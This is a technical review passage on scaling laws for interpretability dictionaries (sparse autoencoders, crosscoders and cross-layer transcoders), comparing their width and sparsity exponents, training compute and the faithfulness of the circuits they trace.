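If the crosscoder's loss and the SAEs' loss follow power laws in compute with the same exponent, their curves are parallel on a log-log plot, and the crosscoder needs the same multiple of the SAEs' compute at every budget. Lindsey and colleagues give the factor of two only for large budgets, so we can't tell from their text whether the curves are parallel.

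Still, the exponents can't be very different unless the factor changes a lot. If the factor fell from four to two while the budget grew a hundredfold, the crosscoder's exponent would be 15% larger than the SAEs'. If it rose from one to two over the same range, the exponent would be 15% smaller. An exponent of 0.06, about the local slope of the GPT-4 compute law, would change by less than 0.01 in either case.

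Because the exponent is so small, a factor of two in compute also corresponds to only a small difference in loss. At equal compute, a crosscoder that is half as efficient would have a loss about 4% higher ($2^{0.06} = 1.04$). (The GPT-4 figure is for reconstruction error alone, so this is only an indication of scale.)

The width exponents might differ because of redundancy. Common features may persist through more layers than rare ones. Widening the dictionary would then add features that span fewer layers, so a crosscoder would save fewer latents by consolidating them, and its advantage per latent would shrink. For example, suppose persistence falls as a power of 0.1 of a feature's rank, so that the feature ranked 100,000th persists through about 37% fewer layers than the one ranked 1,000th. If the crosscoder's exponent is 0.15, the exponent for the stack of SAEs would be $0.15/0.9 \approx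 0.167$. The stack would slowly catch up, but it could never overtake an ideally trained crosscoder, because every feature persists through at least one layer. Nobody seems to have measured how persistence depends on rarity.

Grade (b), equal exponents and floors, would be hard to test even if we had exact exponents from this experiment. The loss includes the L1 penalty, as in Anthropic's SAE frontier, so its slope is not the slope of reconstruction error at fixed sparsity. The crosscoder's loss also sums over 18 layers, which probably have different exponents, as the layers of Gemma 2 2B do. The experiment used only one subject model and one L1 coefficient.

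### Five widths over 32 training snapshots

The clearest later evidence on width comes from crosscoders that span snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, instead of layers. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders to read and reconstruct the layer 6 activations of 32 snapshots of Pythia 160M at once. The equations are those of an acausal crosscoder with snapshots in place of layers, and compute again grows in proportion to the number of snapshots.

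They trained crosscoders at five widths, from 6,144 latents to 98,304, and each increase gave a better trade-off between explained variance and L0, so error kept falling with width over at least this 16-fold range. They didn't fit a scaling law, and one fitted to these results would be hard to interpret for two reasons. L0 varied between dictionaries because they used JumpReLU with a fixed penalty coefficient, and they trained every width on 800 million tokens. If the number of tokens a crosscoder needs grows with width at the rate Gao and colleagues measured for SAEs, the widest would have needed five or six times as many as the narrowest.

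Ge and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each snapshot with identical settings. The crosscoders had similar explained variance and L0 to the SAEs at each snapshot, and a slightly better trade-off between the two on the final snapshot. If the identical settings included width, the crosscoder matched the SAEs with 1/32 of their combined number of latents and about the same compute. This is a better result than for the crosscoder over layers, which had a factor-of-two disadvantage.

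Greater redundancy could explain the difference. Ge and colleagues report that most latents that formed during training kept a substantial decoder vector in more than 60% of snapshots. In the simple model above, a persistence of 60% means the crosscoder needs at most 1.7 times the compute of separate SAEs, and higher persistence brings that ratio closer to 1. The relative efficiency of crosscoders and SAEs may therefore depend mostly on how similar the activations are, rather than on a fixed property of the method.

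### One SAE for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, tried another way to share latents. A multi-layer SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on activations from every layer, with each layer's activation vector as a separate example. A latent has the same decoder direction at every layer, but it can be active at one layer and inactive at the next. A crosscoder latent has a single activation strength shared across layers, and its decoder direction varies by layer. Lawson and colleagues started with a design much like a crosscoder but gave it up, partly because you can't tell from a single shared strength at which layer a feature becomes active.

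Lawson and colleagues ran their main width sweep on Pythia 70M, with 32 active latents per layer and nine widths from 512 to 131,072. Error generally fell as the dictionary grew, except at the last layer, where it rose at the largest widths. They attribute this rise to changes in the share of dead latents. They plot the errors but don't fit a scaling law to them. The 256-fold range would be wide enough to look for a floor in the error, although they trained every width on the same billion tokens.

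They also compared a multi-layer SAE with separate SAEs for the first five of the model's six layers. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and $k = 32$.

| Layer | FVU, separate SAE | FVU, multi-layer SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.121 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.137 |

On average, the multi-layer SAE's error was 9% higher. Training it takes about as much compute as training six separate SAEs of the same width, so it is slightly worse at equal compute. But it has a sixth as many latents as the six SAEs combined. If the separate SAEs were six times narrower, their error would rise by about 20%, assuming a local slope of 0.1. The multi-layer SAE would then be better at equal total width. Lindsey and colleagues found the same pattern, although the equal-width result here depends on the assumed slope.

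The same experiment shows why a crosscoder needs a separate direction for each layer. When Lawson and colleagues applied an SAE to the activations of a neighbouring layer, its FVU rose to between 0.30 and 0.47. The multi-layer SAE handles this change between layers by using different latents at different layers. On a single token, its latents were mostly active at only one layer.

Redundancy also depends on the subject model. Lawson and colleagues found that in larger Pythia models, the activations of neighbouring layers are more alike and a multi-layer SAE's latents are spread over more layers. A crosscoder's advantage per latent may therefore be larger on a large model, and the factor of two in compute for one 18-layer model may not hold for others.

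Gemma Scope 2 could be used to study this, because it covers several model sizes. Google provides weakly causal residual-stream crosscoders for every base Gemma 3 model. They cover four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, and the collection also has SAEs of several widths at those layers. McDougall and colleagues released the multi-layer dictionaries to help researchers study circuits that span layers, and nobody appears to have fitted a scaling law to them. These layers are far apart, so their activations probably overlap less than those of neighbouring layers, and a crosscoder would have less to consolidate.

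### When training is the limit

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *fmxcoders* that crosscoders often don't learn the shared features that exist, contrary to the assumption behind the comparisons so far. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of four language models, using BatchTopK with an average of 64 active latents. To find how many layers a latent depends on, they zeroed one layer's input at a time, measured how much the latent's strength changed, and divided the sum of the changes by the largest one. If removing one layer changes a latent by 60%, removing another changes it by 30% and removing any of the rest has no effect, the score is 1.5. A latent that depends equally on all eight layers scores 8.

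The average score was about 2, while a similar score based on decoder vector lengths was above 7. These latents therefore write to nearly all the layers but respond mainly to one or two. This makes the decoder lengths in Lindsey's crosscoder harder to interpret, since they show where latents write but not which layers they depend on.

Demou and colleagues also trained a factorized crosscoder. In a standard crosscoder, a latent's encoder and decoder vectors for different layers are independent. The factorized version builds them all from a shared set of smaller tensors, so an update based on one layer also changes the weights for others. It had the same width and sparsity as the standard crosscoder, and about the same number of parameters. The FVU values in the table are converted from their explained variance.

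| Subject model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorized crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.074 | 0.130 | 0.064 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.130 | 0.219 | 0.137 |

The standard crosscoder's error is 43% to 76% higher than the SAEs'. The comparison favors the SAEs because, with the same hyperparameters, SAEs for all eight layers would have 131,072 latents in total and 512 active at once, compared with the crosscoder's 16,384 and 64. But the factorized crosscoder has the same disadvantage, and its error roughly matches the SAEs'.

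A standard crosscoder can represent any factorized one exactly by setting its weights to the values the factors produce, so its best possible error is no higher. After training, though, its error was 1.4 to 2 times that of the factorized crosscoder. The gap must come from optimization, perhaps because 300 to 500 million tokens were too few or because the shared hyperparameters didn't suit the standard crosscoder. Each result also comes from a single training run.

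The same cause could explain some of the factor of two that Lindsey and colleagues measured. If so, that figure would understate the redundancy between layers. A scaling law fitted to standard crosscoders would also combine the limits of the architecture with those of the training. Demou and colleagues left larger dictionaries to future work, so it's unknown whether the gap between the two crosscoders grows or shrinks with width.

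## Do the laws hold for cross-layer transcoders?

Zhuo and colleagues measured scaling exponents for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), but such measurements seem to be missing for transcoders and crosscoders. At a fixed number of active latents, error fell as width to the power −0.16. At a fixed width, it fell as the number of active latents to the power −0.13. Each exponent comes from only a fourfold range on one subject model, partly because CLTs take a lot of compute to train. Whether the width exponent matches that of SAEs depends on how you count a CLT's latents.

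### What a CLT costs

A latent in the first layer of a CLT has a decoder vector for every layer of the subject model, but a latent in the last layer has only one. Across $D$ layers, a latent has one encoder vector and an average of $(D+1)/2$ decoder vectors. A latent in a per-layer transcoder (PLT) has one of each, so a CLT has $(D+3)/4$ times as many weights as a set of PLTs with the same number of latents, or 9.75 times as many for a 36-layer model.

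Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, about 8 billion weights and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. At the largest width, 32,768 latents per layer, the CLT has about 94 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the model itself. PLTs of the same width would have fewer than 10 billion.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train CLTs on two open models from Google. For Gemma 2 2B, a CLT with 2 million total latents, trained on 1 billion tokens, would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or roughly 210 hours on one H100 GPU. For the 9B model, a CLT with 5 million latents, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take about 3,800 hours. On the 2B model, PLTs with the same total width and training tokens would take about a seventh of the compute.

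These estimates assume code that multiplies by every decoder weight, including those of inactive latents. Zhuo and colleagues instead look up only the decoder vectors of the 360 latents active on each token. By their operation counts, this cuts the arithmetic in a training step by a factor of about 56, and a CLT then takes only about 2% more arithmetic than PLTs of the same width. But the measured time per step on 128 GPUs fell only from 1.03 seconds to 0.36, a speedup of 2.9. The remaining time is presumably spent moving weights through memory and data between GPUs. A compute law for CLTs could therefore look quite different if compute were measured in GPU hours rather than operations.

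With JumpReLU the saving is less predictable, because the number of active latents varies across tokens and during training. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present *CLT-Forge*, an open-source training library that monitors this number and switches to the lookup method once it is low enough. They found that the lookup became faster below about 100 active latents when the dictionary was 32 times as wide as the residual stream, but only below about 20 when it was eight times as wide. Their CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers, took 17 hours to train on eight H100s. They trained it on 300 million tokens, less than a tenth as many as Zhuo and colleagues used.

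### Anthropic's size sweep

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on two Anthropic models. The CLTs for an 18-layer research model had between 300,000 and 10 million latents in total, and those for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had between 300,000 and 30 million. Larger CLTs did better on both models. The largest one for the research model had an average normalized error of about 11.5%, with 88 active latents per token over all layers. The largest one for Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active latents per token.

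Zhuo and colleagues object that width and sparsity "cannot be separated" in this experiment. The CLTs use JumpReLU, so their L0 can change with width. On Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found that L0 rose with width when the penalty was fixed. They therefore raised the penalty for larger CLTs, and L0 then fell as width grew. As a result, the Haiku CLTs differ in width, penalty and L0. Fewer active latents normally mean more error, so the improvement on Haiku probably understates the effect of width alone.

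The objection is weaker for the 18-layer model, where a constant penalty left L0 roughly unchanged while error fell. If L0 had drifted by 20% over the 33-fold range of widths, and error depended on L0 with the exponent of 0.13 that Zhuo and colleagues measured, the estimated width exponent would be off by less than 0.01. A fit to this sweep could therefore be informative, but Ameisen and colleagues didn't report an exponent.

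However, such a fit would mix the effects of width and training length, because Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of latents. The largest CLT on the research model was trained on about 3 billion tokens, and the largest on Haiku on 16 billion. Longer training makes sense if wider dictionaries need it, but the resulting curve shows neither the error at convergence nor the best error for each compute budget, the two quantities that Gao and colleagues fitted for SAEs.

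Ameisen and colleagues also trained PLTs on every layer. With equal total width, CLTs were better on every metric, including reconstruction error, sparsity and how easily a language model could interpret the latents. The research model's first layer has no MLP, so a CLT covers 17 layers and has five times as many weights per latent as a PLT. With equal training compute, the PLTs would therefore have had about five times as many latents if they were trained on the same number of tokens, but CLTs were still better on some metrics and about equal on others.

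Weakly causal crosscoders, which have the same triangular arrangement of decoders as CLTs, were slightly less efficient than separate SAEs. CLTs may do better against PLTs because MLPs often repeat what earlier MLPs wrote. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, and each layer rescales the stream before reading it. Information written early therefore shrinks relative to the rest unless later layers write it again. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven PLT latents that all represented Copenhagen. The CLT replaced the chain with latents in layer 1.

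The advantage of a CLT can vary a lot between tasks. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, trained a CLT and PLTs on ESM2-8M, a six-layer model of protein sequences. Both dictionaries had 3,200 latents per layer, of which 16 were active. Tsui and colleagues replaced the MLPs with each dictionary and tested how well classifiers built on the original model still worked.

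| Task | Original model | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising protein families (F1 score) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Predicting protein function (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The CLT was far better at the first task but only slightly better at the second. The comparison was at equal width, but the CLT had 2.25 times as many weights.

Tsui and colleagues trained only one size, so we can't estimate a width exponent from their results. Draye and colleagues varied the number of latents to measure memory use and training speed, not error.

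### Exponents at fixed sparsity

Zhuo and colleagues kept L0 from drifting by using TopK. For each token, their method, Cross-Layer TopK, pools the latents of all 36 layers and keeps the 360 with the highest scores. A latent's score is its activation multiplied by the joint length of its decoder vectors, so it reflects how much the latent would add to all the outputs it helps to predict. A layer may have more or fewer active latents than the average of 10.

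They trained separate CLTs for each point and fitted straight lines on log-log axes:

$$\text{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16}, \qquad \text{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}$$

Here $m$ is the width per layer and $k$ is the average number of active latents per layer. The first line covers $m$ from 8,192 to 32,768 with $k=10$, and the second covers $k$ from 5 to 20 with $m=32{,}768$. Doubling the width lowers the error by about 11%, and doubling the number of active latents lowers it by about 9%.

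At $m=32{,}768$ and $k=10$, the measured FVU was 27.1%. Under the first law, it would be about 34% at a quarter of that width. If the law continued to hold at larger widths, halving the FVU from 27.1% would take 76 times as many latents, in a CLT with about 7 trillion weights.

The same paper compares four ways of choosing the active latents in a CLT of this width.

| Rule | Active latents over all layers | FVU | Dead latents |
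|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 3.0% in training |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |

Despite its name, the "Per-Layer TopK" dictionary is a CLT, whose latents write to all later layers. It differs only in having exactly 10 active latents in every layer. Zhuo and colleagues didn't compare their CLTs with PLTs or SAEs on the same model, so we can't tell from their results whether a CLT scales differently from either.

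By the width law, the gain from pooling the layers is worth about 14% more latents. The gap between JumpReLU and TopK is much larger. Part of it comes from JumpReLU's dead latents, which leave it with only about 61% as many live latents as Cross-Layer TopK. If we put its live width and its 452 active latents into the two power laws, they predict an FVU of about 28.5%, well short of the measured 32.2%. As with ReLU and TopK SAEs, most of the difference seems to come from how well the dictionary uses its latents. (Zhuo and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it hadn't activated in about 8 million tokens, so some of JumpReLU's may only be rare.)

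### What a fourfold range leaves open

Zhuo and colleagues fitted no floor, and their range of widths is too short to rule one out. Take a hypothetical law with a floor of 0.15 and a reducible error that falls with an exponent of 0.32:

| Width per layer | Error with a floor of 0.15 | Straight line through the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 16,384 | 0.300 | 0.302 |
| 32,768 | 0.270 | 0.270 |

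The straight line has a slope of 0.16, the same as the measured exponent. In the middle, the two laws differ by only 0.002, a gap that small differences between training runs could hide. Yet they imply very different limits. With the floor, no width could halve the error from 0.270.

Every CLT in the sweeps was trained with the same learning rate and on the same 3.2 billion tokens. If CLTs follow the trends that Gao and colleagues found for SAEs, the widest needs about half the learning rate of the narrowest and 2.5 times as many tokens. The error had levelled off by the end of training, but the learning rate was decreasing for most of that time, which by itself makes error level off. A longer schedule might still have helped the widest CLT.

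The results don't include a compute law either. Such a law gives the lowest error for each compute budget, and finding it requires varying the number of tokens as well as the width. Every run here used the same number of tokens, so the widest CLT used about four times as much compute as the narrowest under the ordinary dense method. Plotting error against compute instead of width would therefore give the same exponent of 0.16. That exponent isn't comparable to the GPT-4 compute law's local slope of about 0.06, which does describe the lowest error for each budget.

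The overall FVU is also an average over 36 layers, some much harder to reconstruct than others. With 10 active latents in every layer, FVU ranged from under 4% in the last layer to over 40% in layers 15 to 19. A layer at 40% counts ten times as much towards the overall slope as one at 4%, so the exponent of 0.16 mainly describes the middle layers. SAE exponents on Gemma 2 2B varied from 0.12 to 0.23 between layers, and a CLT's average could hide a similar spread.

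Cross-Layer TopK makes it even harder to isolate an exponent for one layer. At the largest width, the number of active latents rose to 14.4 in layer 16 and fell to 0.9 in layer 36. Compared with Per-Layer TopK, this allocation lowered the error in the first 27 layers and raised it in the last nine. The total stays at 360 active latents, but if each layer's share changes as the dictionary widens, a layer's error reflects both its width and its share.

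### Do the exponents match those of SAEs?

Zhuo and colleagues describe their exponents as "of the same order" as those implied by the GPT-4 law for SAEs. Their straight-line fits absorb any floor into the exponent, so testing this claim requires the local slope of the GPT-4 law with its floor included.

Take the middle of their width range, 16,384 latents per layer with 10 active. At these values, the GPT-4 law has a width exponent of 0.114, a reducible error of 0.366 and a floor of 0.220. The local slope is therefore

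$$0.114 \times \frac{0.366}{0.366+0.220} \approx 0.07$$

Measured this way, the CLT's error falls more than twice as fast. But an SAE has only one layer of latents, so its width and sparsity have no obvious counterparts in a CLT. If we count active latents over the whole CLT but still count width per layer, the slope rises to 0.15. If we total both over all 36 layers, it is 0.09. A fourth way is to count only the latents that can help predict a given output. For layer 18, these are the 294,912 latents of the first 18 layers, of which about 180 would be active if activity were spread evenly.

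| What counts as width and sparsity | Width | Active latents | SAE slope in width | SAE slope in active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both per layer | 16,384 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Width per layer, active latents in total | 16,384 | 360 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Latents that can write to layer 18 | 294,912 | 180 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Both in total | 589,824 | 360 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Measured for the CLT | – | – | 0.16 | 0.13 |

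(The last column uses twice the widths shown, because Zhuo and colleagues varied sparsity only at their largest width.)

For sparsity, the SAE law predicts an exponent between 0.13 and 0.16 however we count width and active latents, and the CLT's exponent of 0.13 fits. For width, the law closely matches the CLT only if we count width per layer but active latents over the whole model, which is hard to justify because it mixes two conventions. All three consistent ways of counting give slopes of 0.07 to 0.10, so by these counts the CLT gains more from extra width than an SAE would.

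Every consistent count also requires extrapolating the SAE law beyond the data it was fitted to. Gao and colleagues fitted it to SAEs with 32 to 512 active latents and roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents in total. Ten active latents is below the first range, and totals of 294,912 and 589,824 latents are above the second. Only the mixed count stays within both ranges, but that doesn't make it the right way to count.

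Even a clear difference in slope wouldn't prove that the CLT architecture scales better. GPT-4 is much larger than Qwen3-8B, and Gao and colleagues found that width exponents were smaller for larger subject models. The SAEs also reconstructed the residual stream, while the CLTs predicted MLP outputs. On models closer in size to Qwen3-8B, straight-line SAE exponents span a range that includes 0.16, as the spread between layers of Gemma 2 2B shows. Zhuo and colleagues are therefore right that the exponents are of the same order, but the claim is weak because it would also be true if the CLT's width exponent were 0.08.

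### Lower error and better circuits

Researchers train CLTs to trace circuits, the steps by which a language model arrives at an output. They replace the model's MLPs with the CLT and draw an attribution graph, which links the prompt's tokens to the active latents and the latents to the predicted token. Wherever the CLT fails to reproduce an MLP's output, the graph contains an error node, whose contribution nobody can interpret. If a lower FVU makes the graph more useful, less of the prediction should depend on error nodes.

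The replacement score is the share of influence on the predicted token that comes from paths that start at the prompt's tokens and pass only through latents. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes with each weighted by its influence. Suppose the predicted token gets 80% of its input from latents and 20% from error nodes, and those latents get 75% of theirs from the prompt and the rest from error nodes. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.60$, and the completeness score is 0.78.

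Zhuo and colleagues computed both scores on 100 prompts.

| Rule | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

JumpReLU has by far the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active latents, which give influence more paths that avoid error nodes. The gaps between the lower three scores are small for a sample of 100 prompts, but the ranking clearly doesn't follow FVU. A scaling law for FVU is therefore not a scaling law for how much of a circuit the CLT captures.

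A more serious objection is that a CLT can reconstruct every output correctly and still misrepresent how the model computes it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this with a small hand-wired network. The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and a single neuron in the second layer combines the results.

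Their CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents activated on combinations of the inputs and wrote the answer directly into the second layer, like entries in a lookup table. In the real network, the second layer depends on the results of the two comparisons, and switching off its neuron destroys the answer. A circuit traced through the CLT would show the inputs producing the answer in one step. PLTs trained on the same network recovered both steps, because a PLT latent can write only to its own layer.

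Under the usual training objectives, a CLT can lower its loss by having early latents do the work of later ones. With TopK, a latent counts once toward the limit on active latents, however many layers it writes to. The JumpReLU penalty of Ameisen and colleagues uses the joint length of a latent's decoder vectors, so writing to many layers adds little to the penalty, as it would in a crosscoder.

Lange and colleagues found signs of this in real language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, but PLTs trained the same way showed no such pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, they traced how the model predicts "sell" as the next word in a phrase from a widely used software licence. The PLT circuit included latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and these latents also responded to unrelated text. The CLT circuit ran almost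 directly from latents in the first two layers to the prediction. The PLT circuit therefore suggests that the model relies largely on general grammar, while the CLT circuit suggests that it has memorized the licence.

This evidence is less conclusive than the toy example. The hand-wired network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table for it needs few latents, but one for a language model could need far more than any CLT has. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit for the licence, so the CLT's account could be correct. In the CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues, early layers also get more latents than their low error would suggest. But the active latents are not concentrated in the first layers, and from layer 5 to layer 27 their number closely follows how hard each layer is to reconstruct.

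Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual latents in the 18-layer model and compared the effects on other latents with those the attribution graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were informative but far from exact. When they perturbed the real model and its CLT-based substitute in the same way, the responses had similar directions at first but diverged over several layers. Although CLTs may skip steps, PLTs were only about as faithful by this measure on this model, and PLT errors built up slightly faster in the largest dictionaries.

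The replacement score can't settle the dispute, because a CLT can raise it by skipping real steps. If a fifth of the influence is lost to error nodes at every step, a path of two steps keeps 64% and a path of four steps keeps 41%. A CLT that skips two real steps would therefore score higher without reconstructing any layer better. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the average path was 2.3 steps long in the CLT's graph and 3.7 in the PLTs'. Some of that difference may come from merging repeated work, as with the Copenhagen latents, and some from skipping real intermediate steps, but both raise the score.

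One proposed remedy is to penalize the sum of the decoder lengths instead, as Lindsey and colleagues did for crosscoders. Jakob Hansen tried this on CLTs for Qwen3 models and reported in a forum comment that it made little difference to how active latents were spread across layers. That suggests the form of the penalty isn't the only cause of the imbalance, although he described the experiment as small and didn't test the circuits.

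The problem matters for scaling laws if it gets worse as CLTs get wider, which could happen because a wider dictionary has room for a larger lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues saw slight signs of this. In their largest CLTs, the direction of the response to a perturbation matched the real model a little less well than in smaller ones, and the size of the response was further off. They suspect the size errors arise because their substitute model holds the normalization steps fixed. Reconstruction error was still falling over the same range of widths.
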